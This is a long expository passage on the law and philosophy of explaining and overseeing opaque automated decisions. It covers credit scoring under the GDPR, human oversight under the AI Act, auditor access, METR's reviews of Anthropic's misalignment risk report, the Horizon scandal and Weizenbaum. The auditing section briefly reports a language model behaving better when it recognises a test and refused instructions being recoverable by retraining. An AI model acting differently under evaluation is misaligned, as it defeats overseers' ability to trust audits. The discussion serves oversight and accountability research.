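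For the same reason, the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, or the person can't use it to contest the decision. The judges added that a company must explain its decision however complex the calculation is. A firm that uses a neural network therefore can't satisfy the law by sending a customer billions of weights, and it can't refuse to explain a decision because the network is too complicated.

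The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, and the Swiss legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* calls it a good method. In the invented example, CK would learn that she would have got the contract if her address had earned 20 marks instead of 11. The firm could tell her this even if its model were a black box.

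CK would still not know why her district gets only 11 marks. But she could now ask, and she could argue that her neighbours' payments are poor evidence about her own. The judgment requires the firm to explain what caused the result so that the customer can dispute whether it was justified. The explanation doesn't have to show that the firm's criteria are fair.

The judgment's wording leaves some doubt about how much a company has to reveal. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The corresponding paragraph in the English text of the judgment mentions only which data. The press release is not binding, but its broader reading fits the rest of the judgment better, because a bare list of data would hardly explain a procedure.

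Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A similar rule in Wisconsin would have let a judge examine the COMPAS formula in private.

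CK had a stronger right to an explanation of a decision about a €10 contract than Loomis had to an explanation of a score used in sentencing him to prison. The comparison is limited because the courts applied different laws. Loomis relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, while CK relied on a data protection law that does not cover sentencing by criminal courts.

### The law at the end of 2026

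Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR still apply as they did when the court ruled. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A loan applicant may therefore have the same rights even if an employee of the lender turns her down.

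The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that this position would also make it easier for organizations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. That could affect people who ask for information under Article 15. None of this is law yet, and negotiations with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament has agreed its own position.

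Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organization that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes a real part. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

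It is less clear when people can start to use the right in Article 86. An amendment deferred the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as De Smedt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus On AI*. Article 86 is separate from those duties, so the right may apply from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, so a company could argue that nobody can rely on it until the rules for those systems take effect.

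### Whether the demand is a double standard

Article 15(1)(h) would have given CK no right to an explanation if a human clerk had assessed her credit without a computer. Some philosophers think that such demands for explanation hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that human decisions often depend on intuitions that nobody puts into words, and that people are frequently wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They think that if society accepts such reasons from people, it should not demand a complete account of a machine's inner workings.

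Experiments on "choice blindness" support their description of people. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes one by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who showed participants two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. By sleight of hand, the experimenters then gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement, and some then received false feedback that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many accepted the feedback and explained why they held that view.

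These experiments show how easily people can give sincere but false reasons, but not how often a loan officer or a judge does so. Few people could say exactly why they prefer one face to another, whereas a loan officer works from a file and usually has rules to follow.

Even if people were as opaque as machines, the objection would answer only some demands for reasons, such as a demand for a full causal account from machines but not from people. Babic and colleagues make no such demand. They use similar evidence about human judges to support their own view, arguing that because judges may not know what moved them, it makes sense to review the reasons they state. They would ask a hospital for the same thing whether a doctor or an algorithm had ranked the patients.

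The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose reply Peters also discusses, points out that important human decisions are made within institutions, where legal norms and checks by other people can make up for some of the weaknesses of an individual mind. For example, a defendant can appeal against a biased judge's sentence, and the appeal court can correct it without knowing what the judge was thinking. This reply justifies stricter rules for machines only where such checks are missing, and institutions could create those checks for machines too.

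### Reasons as commitments

Peters thinks that the comparison between people and machines overlooks what happens after somebody gives a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant because he lacked experience. If she then hires somebody with even less experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. She knows this, so she has a motive to make experience count in future. Even if her stated reason was false, it can become true of her later decisions. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons.

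He finds support in the same experiments that seem to discredit human explanations. When Johansson's team later showed participants the same two faces, those the team had tricked kept choosing the face they had given reasons for. In Strandberg's study, the changed opinions lasted for at least a week, especially among participants who had explained them.

A separate program that explains a black box has no such effect on it. Peters imagines a model that uses prisoners' ethnicity to predict whether they will reoffend. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so the explanation program wrongly reports that age was decisive. The black box goes on using ethnicity, and the explanation stays false until a programmer notices. Peters worries that people will trust such explanations too much, because they are used to people who try to live up to the reasons they give.

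Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, and his evidence supports no more than that. The evidence is also awkward, because the participants were acting in line with reasons that the experimenters had tricked them into giving. If a prejudiced loan officer refuses a woman because of her accent but tells her she hasn't been in her job long enough, he may apply that rule to later applicants. But the explanation he gave her is still false, and he could give the next applicant with an accent a different excuse.

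Peters infers that people are fairly reliable about their reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. The lack of accusations is weak evidence where nobody compares the decisions. Colleagues may notice when a recruiter is inconsistent, but a rejected borrower rarely sees anyone else's file. Peters expects the effect to be strongest in fields such as medicine and law, where other professionals check the decisions.

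### When an AI system states its own reasons

His argument is about separate explanation programs such as LIME, but a language model can write a decision and the reasons for it in the same text. Experiments would have to determine whether those reasons match what produced the decision. Whether the reasons regulate later decisions depends largely on how people use the model.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose it refuses a loan because the applicant has been in her job for only three months, and then assesses a second applicant in the same conversation. The stated reason can influence the second decision, much as the recruiter's did. But if the bank processes each application separately, the first reason has no effect on the second decision. The model may then refuse one person for changing jobs and approve another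 who changed jobs more recently. A customer's criticism will not alter this unless somebody retrains the model, changes its instructions or adds the criticism to its input.

The bank can commit to the stated reason, even though the model does not, by adopting it as policy and putting it into the instructions for every application. It can also run thousands of applications through the model that differ only in how long the applicant has held their job, and check whether the decisions change as the policy implies. No bank could test a loan officer so thoroughly. If the decisions don't follow the policy, the bank has to correct them or stop giving customers that reason.

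## The view that control belongs to overseers, auditors and courts

A bank that adopts its model's stated reasons as policy needs one employee to write the policy, another to test the model against it, and a third to handle complaints. Perhaps none of them knows how the model reaches a score. Many lawyers and regulators think no single person needs to understand a black box as long as somebody monitors it in use, somebody independent checks it, and somebody has to answer for the harm it causes.

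Societies already control aircraft and medicines in roughly this way. But each part of an airliner has an engineer who understands it, while Koskinen argued that nobody understands opaque AI well enough to take responsibility for it. Dividing the work doesn't supply that understanding. Defenders of the institutional view therefore have to show that people can watch, check and answer for a system without it.

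### The clerk who can release a payment

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to score claimants for suspected fraud. If a score is above 0.8, the office stops the claimant's payments unless a clerk releases them. The model gives 0.91 to a man who received £6,000 last month. The money was an insurance payout after a burst pipe flooded his flat, and the office's rules do not count such payouts as income. The clerk should release his payments, but she can fail to in four ways.

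Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The clerk lacks it if she spots the payout and clicks "release", but the office's software records her click as a comment and stops the payment anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option and compare it to a stop button that doesn't work.

She may have a working button but lack epistemic access. If her screen shows only a name and the number 0.91, she has no reason to release this payment rather than any other. She needs to know about the payout, what the score means and what her click will do. She doesn't need to know the model's weights, because Sterz and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge to do the job, which a bank statement would provide here.

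Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it out. An exhausted clerk at the end of a double shift might read the statement and decide to release the payment, but click "confirm" instead. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

Finally, she may be alert, informed and able to act, but have the wrong intentions. If the office rates its clerks by how much money they save, she may leave the payment stopped to improve her figures. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let its output stand for fear of explaining themselves badly.

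Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, drawing on earlier philosophers. This gives them a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The clerk who leaves the payment stopped to improve her figures is morally responsible for the man's unpaid rent, but she is not an effective overseer. The clerk who sees only a number is not responsible for the unpaid rent, whatever her intentions. An office that denies its clerks the means to catch mistakes therefore can't fairly blame them for missing some. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

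The formula follows from definitions, so it is not evidence that clerks who meet the conditions catch many errors. Experiments would have to test that. The formula also doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues say this depends on the context and deliberately set no threshold. In the flooded man's case, a document shows whether the model is wrong. But if the model predicted that he would commit fraud next year, no document could show whether the prediction was right, and the clerk would have to know how reliable the model is for people like him.

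The conditions also limit how far an office can divide the work. Suppose the clerk sees the bank statement, but only her supervisor, who sees just the score, can release payments. Together they have the knowledge and the power to correct the mistake, but neither has both. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, provided that each of them meets the conditions. The supervisor meets them only once he has received the clerk's note about the statement, and the note helps the claimant only if it arrives before the rent is due.

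### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven looked for a kind of control that does not depend on having someone ready to stop the system. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

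In the benefits office, the system includes the clerks and the rules as well as the model. It satisfies the tracking condition if it stops payments to people who hide income but not to flood victims. If the law exempts another kind of payment next year, the system's decisions have to change too. Tracing fails if the vendor's engineers have never heard of the exemptions, the managers take the vendor's word that the model works, and the clerks see only scores. All of them helped to stop the man's payments, but none understood what the system would do to someone like him.

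Tracking can succeed with nobody watching, as when a car's automatic brake does what the driver would have wanted. It can also fail despite a diligent overseer. The clerk may handle every claim in her queue correctly while the model puts claims there for a bad reason, such as the claimant's nationality.

It is hard to establish whether the condition holds for a black box. A model's outputs may match people's reasons in every test and still depend on something else, as with the network that sorted tanks by the weather. Officials, taxpayers and claimants may also disagree about which reasons should count.

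### What Article 14 requires

The EU has made some of this a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems, including many that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

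- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Sterz and colleagues, who studied an almost final version of the Act, find that the duties about overriding and stopping involve causal power and self-control, while those about understanding involve epistemic access. None of the duties requires an overseer to know every detail of the system. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the article, because the law regulates what people do. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list mentions a system's output but never its input. This gap is serious in the flooded man's case, because the clerk can find the mistake only by looking at the £6,000 that went into the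 model. Article 26 separately requires organizations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that De Smedt describes, postponed Article 14 along with other duties. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until it applies, it does not oblige anyone to give the clerk more than a number.

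### What auditors can find out

A well-equipped clerk still sees only one claim at a time, so each flag may look reasonable even if the model flags people born abroad twice as often as others with the same finances. An auditor can compare thousands of claims to look for such a disparity.

How much an auditor can learn depends on the access the system's owner gives her. With black-box access, she can submit inputs and read the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under review. It also lets the auditor test cases that have not yet arisen. She might submit 5,000 pairs of invented claims, each pair differing only in the claimant's place of birth, and compare the scores. She could not test a human official this way, because the official would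 soon get tired or suspicious.

The paper also holds that such results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong because it assumes that the auditor gets the same system as the public and that the system behaves the same way during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a language model may also behave better when it recognizes a test.

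*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. One reason is that queries easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, an auditor who tries 3,000 claims at random has about a 74% chance of missing it (0.9999^3000).

White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights and the activity inside the network. She can then calculate which small changes to a claim would raise its score fastest, and use those changes to search for failures. She can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples. Retraining matters most for language models, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the instructions, and a little retraining can bring them out. Casper and colleagues place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It lets the auditor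 see some of the internal values, such as the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word.

They also want "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Staff can supply more information of this kind. Suppose the benefits model learned from cases in which investigators had found fraud, and the investigators had mostly looked in two districts. An auditor could find by querying the model that people in these districts get higher scores, and might learn from the weights how the model produces them. But the auditor would need the files, or a talk with a former investigator, to learn that hardly anybody had looked for fraud elsewhere.

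Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the company's own computers without being able to copy the model, and that other industries already protect secrets during audits with secure sites and contracts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the lower risk of leaks as an advantage of black-box access, but does not settle when an audit needs more access than that.

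### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have become a test of how such audits work in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its latest *Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked a strong ability to do harm covertly, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that it could probably mitigate most of the remaining dangers. It concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

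On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

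The reviewers' reasons matter more here than their conclusion. An inspector may agree that a bridge is safe because only bicycles have crossed it so far, but that does not show it is safe for lorries. The reviewers' reassurance weakens as the models become more capable, and they did not think the evidence about alignment was strong enough to replace it.

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its published report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they examined the company's argument but not its models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

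METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

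This time Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about how fast its research was speeding up. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. Although the auditors saw more than in October, outsiders could check less of the evidence behind their conclusions.

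Mother Jones also reports doubts about METR's independence. METR sees only what companies agree to show it, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books. Anthropic offered a job to someone who was working on METR's research into research speed, and that person declined. METR has since begun requiring anyone in this position to withdraw, and it takes no money from AI companies. Its reviews can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

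Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Cotra thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are still too vague to verify, so auditors should investigate open questions, as scientists do, instead of just checking a company's claims. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the auditors and make it harder for companies to choose friendly ones.

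McCandlish's objection is a real difficulty for this proposal. If publishing certain evidence would be dangerous, the law could require companies to show it to a public authority, much as the Court of Justice required for trade secrets in CK's case. The authority would not depend on the company's goodwill, but the public would still have to trust the authority's verdict.

### When a court presumes that the computer is right

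People who have already been harmed need a court, and whether it can help them depends heavily on who has to prove what. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly. Computer Weekly reports that the presumption replaced this section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. The commission had accepted that most computer errors are either easy to detect or come from wrong data.

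The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, was a disastrous exception. Self-employed sub-postmasters run many of Britain's local post offices, and from 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu maintained. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often concluded that the sub-postmaster had stolen the money. Horizon did not use machine learning, but it was a black box to the sub-postmasters, who saw the totals but could not find out how the program had calculated them.

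The Post Office accused Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly sought more information about faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, without success. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2019 a civil court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. The Law Gazette reports that the wrongful convictions of hundreds of sub-postmasters, including Misra, led the government to acknowledge the limits of the presumption that computers work correctly.

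In theory, a defendant only has to point to evidence that the computer may have gone wrong to defeat the presumption. The prosecution must then prove that it was working. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and bug reports, so the defendant was the person least able to get that evidence.

The presumption also rests on a mistake about probability. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 12,000 branches each submit an account every month, and one account in 10,000 shows a large shortfall that isn't real. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters at another 14 branches steal similar sums that year, about half of all the large shortfalls are false, even though 99.99% of accounts contain no such error. Because prosecutors pick accounts that show shortfalls, a court can't infer from a computer's general reliability that a particular shortfall is real.

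The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The consultation closed that April, and in September 2026 the ministry's page still showed no outcome. According to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, any reform would cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. The two may be hard to tell apart, since many phones now use AI to sharpen photographs. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and mentions a bug in the court service's computer system that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

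### When a court presumes that the product is defective

The European Union has moved the burden in the opposite direction for people injured by products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer must pay for the damage its defective product causes even if it was not at fault. An official correction of May 2026 settled that the directive applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026.

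Suppose an insulin pump that uses a neural network to set doses gives a user an overdose. She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. So a single wrong dose doesn't automatically make the pump defective, just as a medicine with a rare side effect may still be acceptably safe. She can't say what in the network produced the dose, and the manufacturer may not know either.

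Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form that people can easily understand. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the pump was defective.

Even full disclosure may leave her with millions of weights. Under Article 10(4), if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely. She might do so with a log showing a dose five times her usual one and other users' reports of similar overdoses. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. She can therefore win without any explanation of how the network works, though she still needs evidence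 of what it did.

In the Horizon cases, the party that controlled the software benefited from its opacity, whereas the directive makes such a party bear much of the risk that nobody can explain what happened. The comparison is limited because the English presumption concerns evidence in criminal trials and the directive concerns compensation, so the directive would not have kept Misra out of prison.

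The directive would not help the man with the flooded flat either. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover people who have only lost money because a model stopped their benefits or refused them a loan. They have to appeal against the decision or rely on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law.

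### Who is to blame

Strict liability seems to answer a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually blame an operator who misuses a machine, or a manufacturer whose machine does not do what it should. Both practices assume that somebody could have predicted and controlled what the machine would do. Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn, because their behaviour comes from experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. He thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody could justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, nobody in such cases has the epistemic access that responsibility requires.

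The gap is narrower than Matthias suggested, because people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot foresee the outcome. Suppose the pump's manufacturer knows that about one dose in a million will be dangerously high. It can defend selling the pump if the device saves far more people than it harms, but it can't deny its part in the overdose. The tracing condition works this way, focusing on the people who understood what the system could do when they decided to build or use it.

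Matthias's argument is strongest for harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. Strict liability could cover such harm because it doesn't depend on fault, but the directive exempts a manufacturer that proves the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Member states may remove this defence in some cases. The manufacturer must show more than that its own engineers failed to find the defect. It might argue that nobody yet knows how to search a large network for such defects, and the injured user might answer that a longer trial with more patients would have revealed this one. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

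The manufacturer can't easily avoid liability by blaming what the pump learned after it was sold. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer normally isn't liable if the defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence doesn't apply if the defect comes from software still under its control, including updates.

Paying for harm is also different from being to blame for it. The parents in Peters's example pay for what their three-year-old breaks, but they may have done nothing wrong. A manufacturer's insurer can compensate the user of the pump without anybody having to explain the overdose or change how the company tests its products. Strict liability does give the company a financial reason to prevent another overdose. But some victims want more than compensation. Former sub-postmasters have continued to call for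 prosecutions of people at the Post Office and Fujitsu, even after being compensated.

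## The view that some decisions should not be handed over

Some critics argue that certain decisions should stay with people, and that if nobody could follow how a system would make them, this is a reason not to use it. They raise this objection before a decision is handed over, while overseers, auditors and courts deal with decisions that somebody has already given to a machine.

### Weizenbaum's case for withholding tasks

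Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became known in the 1960s for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts how his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Reactions like hers alarmed him, and he became a leading critic of his own field.

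In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum argued that programs nobody understood were already in charge of important matters, such as the Pentagon's war games and the selection of targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had worked on such systems for years, adding techniques until the result worked, and most of them had left by the time anyone used it. He contrasted these systems with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Apart from programming errors, a user who rejects one of Mathlab's results has to disagree with a mathematical theory that she can look up, whereas the target lists were not based on any such theory.

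Weizenbaum concluded that people were acting on rules that no one knew explicitly and no one could safely change, because any large alteration might stop the system from working. He also thought responsibility had vanished. When his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree, but he could not do this with a program that had, in effect, no author.

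The first consequence applies even more to neural networks than to the programs he knew, because no theory dictates their weights. The second applies less, because a bank can retrain its credit model overnight without understanding it, although it may not know what else it has changed. The EU's product liability rules also show that a law can hold somebody responsible for a machine nobody understands.

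Better programs might be enough to answer these complaints. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum as writing that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. But in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he also argued for withholding some tasks from computers altogether, for two different reasons.

Weizenbaum gave two reasons for not handing some decisions to computers. The first was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so they should not yet be given tasks that demand wisdom. This argument gets weaker as computers get better. His second reason applies however capable they become. He accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In a longer version of the passage, which *Judging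 Computation* quotes, he calls the issue ethical, not technological.

He explained what was wrong with these bases in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI. Weizenbaum saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it learns about the world through a different kind of experience from a human being's. Suppose a program sentences a burglar to three years, as a wise judge would have done. On Weizenbaum's view, it would still be wrong to let the program decide, because it doesn't know what three years in prison are like.

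This argument works better for sentencing than for diagnosis. A patient with a tumour needs it found, and it matters little to her whether the doctor or machine that finds it understands illness as people do. Punishment is different if part of its purpose is for people who could have been in the offender's place to hold him to account.

Psychotherapy, Weizenbaum's own example, is harder to classify. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while harming the patient, and that people treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. The second claim is a prediction about patients, and he offered no evidence for it. If patients recovered and thought no less of themselves, he would have to rely on his other fear, that machine therapy would damage a whole culture's idea of what a human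 being is, which would be much harder to test.

### Efficient means to unexamined ends

The German philosopher Max Horkheimer had complained more broadly in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that reason had once included judging which ends are worth pursuing, but in industrial societies had shrunk to finding efficient means to ends that people take for granted. Someone who reasons only in this way can work out how to run a prison cheaply, but not whether it is reasonable to imprison so many people.

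Weizenbaum made a similar complaint when he wrote that a simple man asks "is it good?" and technology asks "will it work?" His book quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the officials who planned the Vietnam War calculated instead of judging. A blog post, *the consequences of materialist* (2021), reproduces more of her essay, including an example in which planners calculate that an action has an 80% chance of not leading to a general war. Arendt denies that this entitles them to go ahead, because the remaining 20% risk is so enormous. A defender of calculation could reply that the planners had merely miscalculated, by counting the chance of war but not the harm it would do, but Arendt thought that nobody could calculate that harm.

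Horkheimer's complaint applies equally to a clerk following a rulebook, so it isn't by itself an argument against opaque machines, but opacity does make ends harder to examine. If a benefits office has a written rule that treats insurance payouts as income, officials can read it and object. If the office instead trains a network on past investigations, the office may pursue the investigators' priorities for years without anyone having decided that it should.

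### Why societies delegate anyway

According to Edge's *A Crisis of Control*, the historian James Beniger argued that societies handed so much to machines in order to regain control. In the nineteenth century, industry learned to process materials faster than people could process information about what was happening. Trains crashed, supply did not match demand, and government services broke down. Beniger called this a crisis of control. Automated data processing eventually ended it, beginning with inventions such as the punch-card tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the US census.

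Weizenbaum had worked on a later case of the same kind in the 1950s, when he helped General Electric develop a system to process cheques that Bank of America staff were handling manually. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Americans wrote four billion cheques in 1943 and eight billion in 1952, and bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. Weizenbaum later disapproved of such rescues. The New Republic reports that he argued computers had arrived just in time to preserve institutions that might otherwise have had to change radically.

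The Edge essay describes the present as the reverse of Beniger's crisis, because data processing has now outpaced people's ability to monitor it. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new program with a hidden bug. Its programmers could read the code, but not fast enough to keep control of the program. They needed 45 minutes to find and fix the bug, and by then the program had made more than four million deals, about 1,500 a second.

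Governments faced opacity long before AI, the philosopher Eric Schliesser argues in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay on the Crooked Timber blog. He starts from Rousseau's observation that a ruler cannot be everywhere at once and so needs officials. Their records make the population easier to survey, but nobody at the top can follow everything the officials do. So the state hires specialists, sets up auditors, and relies on courts to settle disputed facts. These bodies are also hard to follow and need supervision. Schliesser expects large language models (LLMs) to speed up this cycle, but he does not think they create a new kind of problem for government.

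If Schliesser is right, nobody can object to a system merely because it is opaque, since the same objection would apply to every ministry. But he does see one serious difficulty, which is learning from an LLM's failures. After a plane crash, investigators use the wreckage and the flight recorder to find the cause, and the industry learns from it. LLMs have no equivalent of a flight recorder, he says, so people will learn less from each failure. D. S. Battistoli, commenting on the essay, adds that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why officials acted as they did, but no auditor can trace how an LLM produced its output.

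Both of them overstate the difference. A company can store everything a model received and wrote, then run the same model again with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a crashed plane or a retired official. Another commenter, SusanC, points out that the reasoning some models write down before they answer often shows what went wrong. These methods work only if the company has kept the records and the old version of the model, so somebody has to require companies to keep both.

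### When delegation pays

Carabantes (2020) asks whether it is rational to delegate tasks to opaque agents, citing both Horkheimer and Weizenbaum. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) later treated delegation to AI mathematically in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They weigh how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning which problems and options it has access to.

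In one of their examples, Alice can choose whether to open a box. The box is equally likely to cost her $5, pay her $3 or pay her $8. The average is a gain of $2, so she opens it if she decides for herself. Bob knows more than she does, because he learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. But he may also have his own interest. He is equally likely to gain an extra $4 whenever he opens a box or to lose $3.

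| Amount Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob with Alice's aims | Bob gains $4 by opening | Bob loses $3 by opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$5 | $5.50 | opens | opens | opens |
| $3 | $1.50 | opens | opens | leaves it shut |
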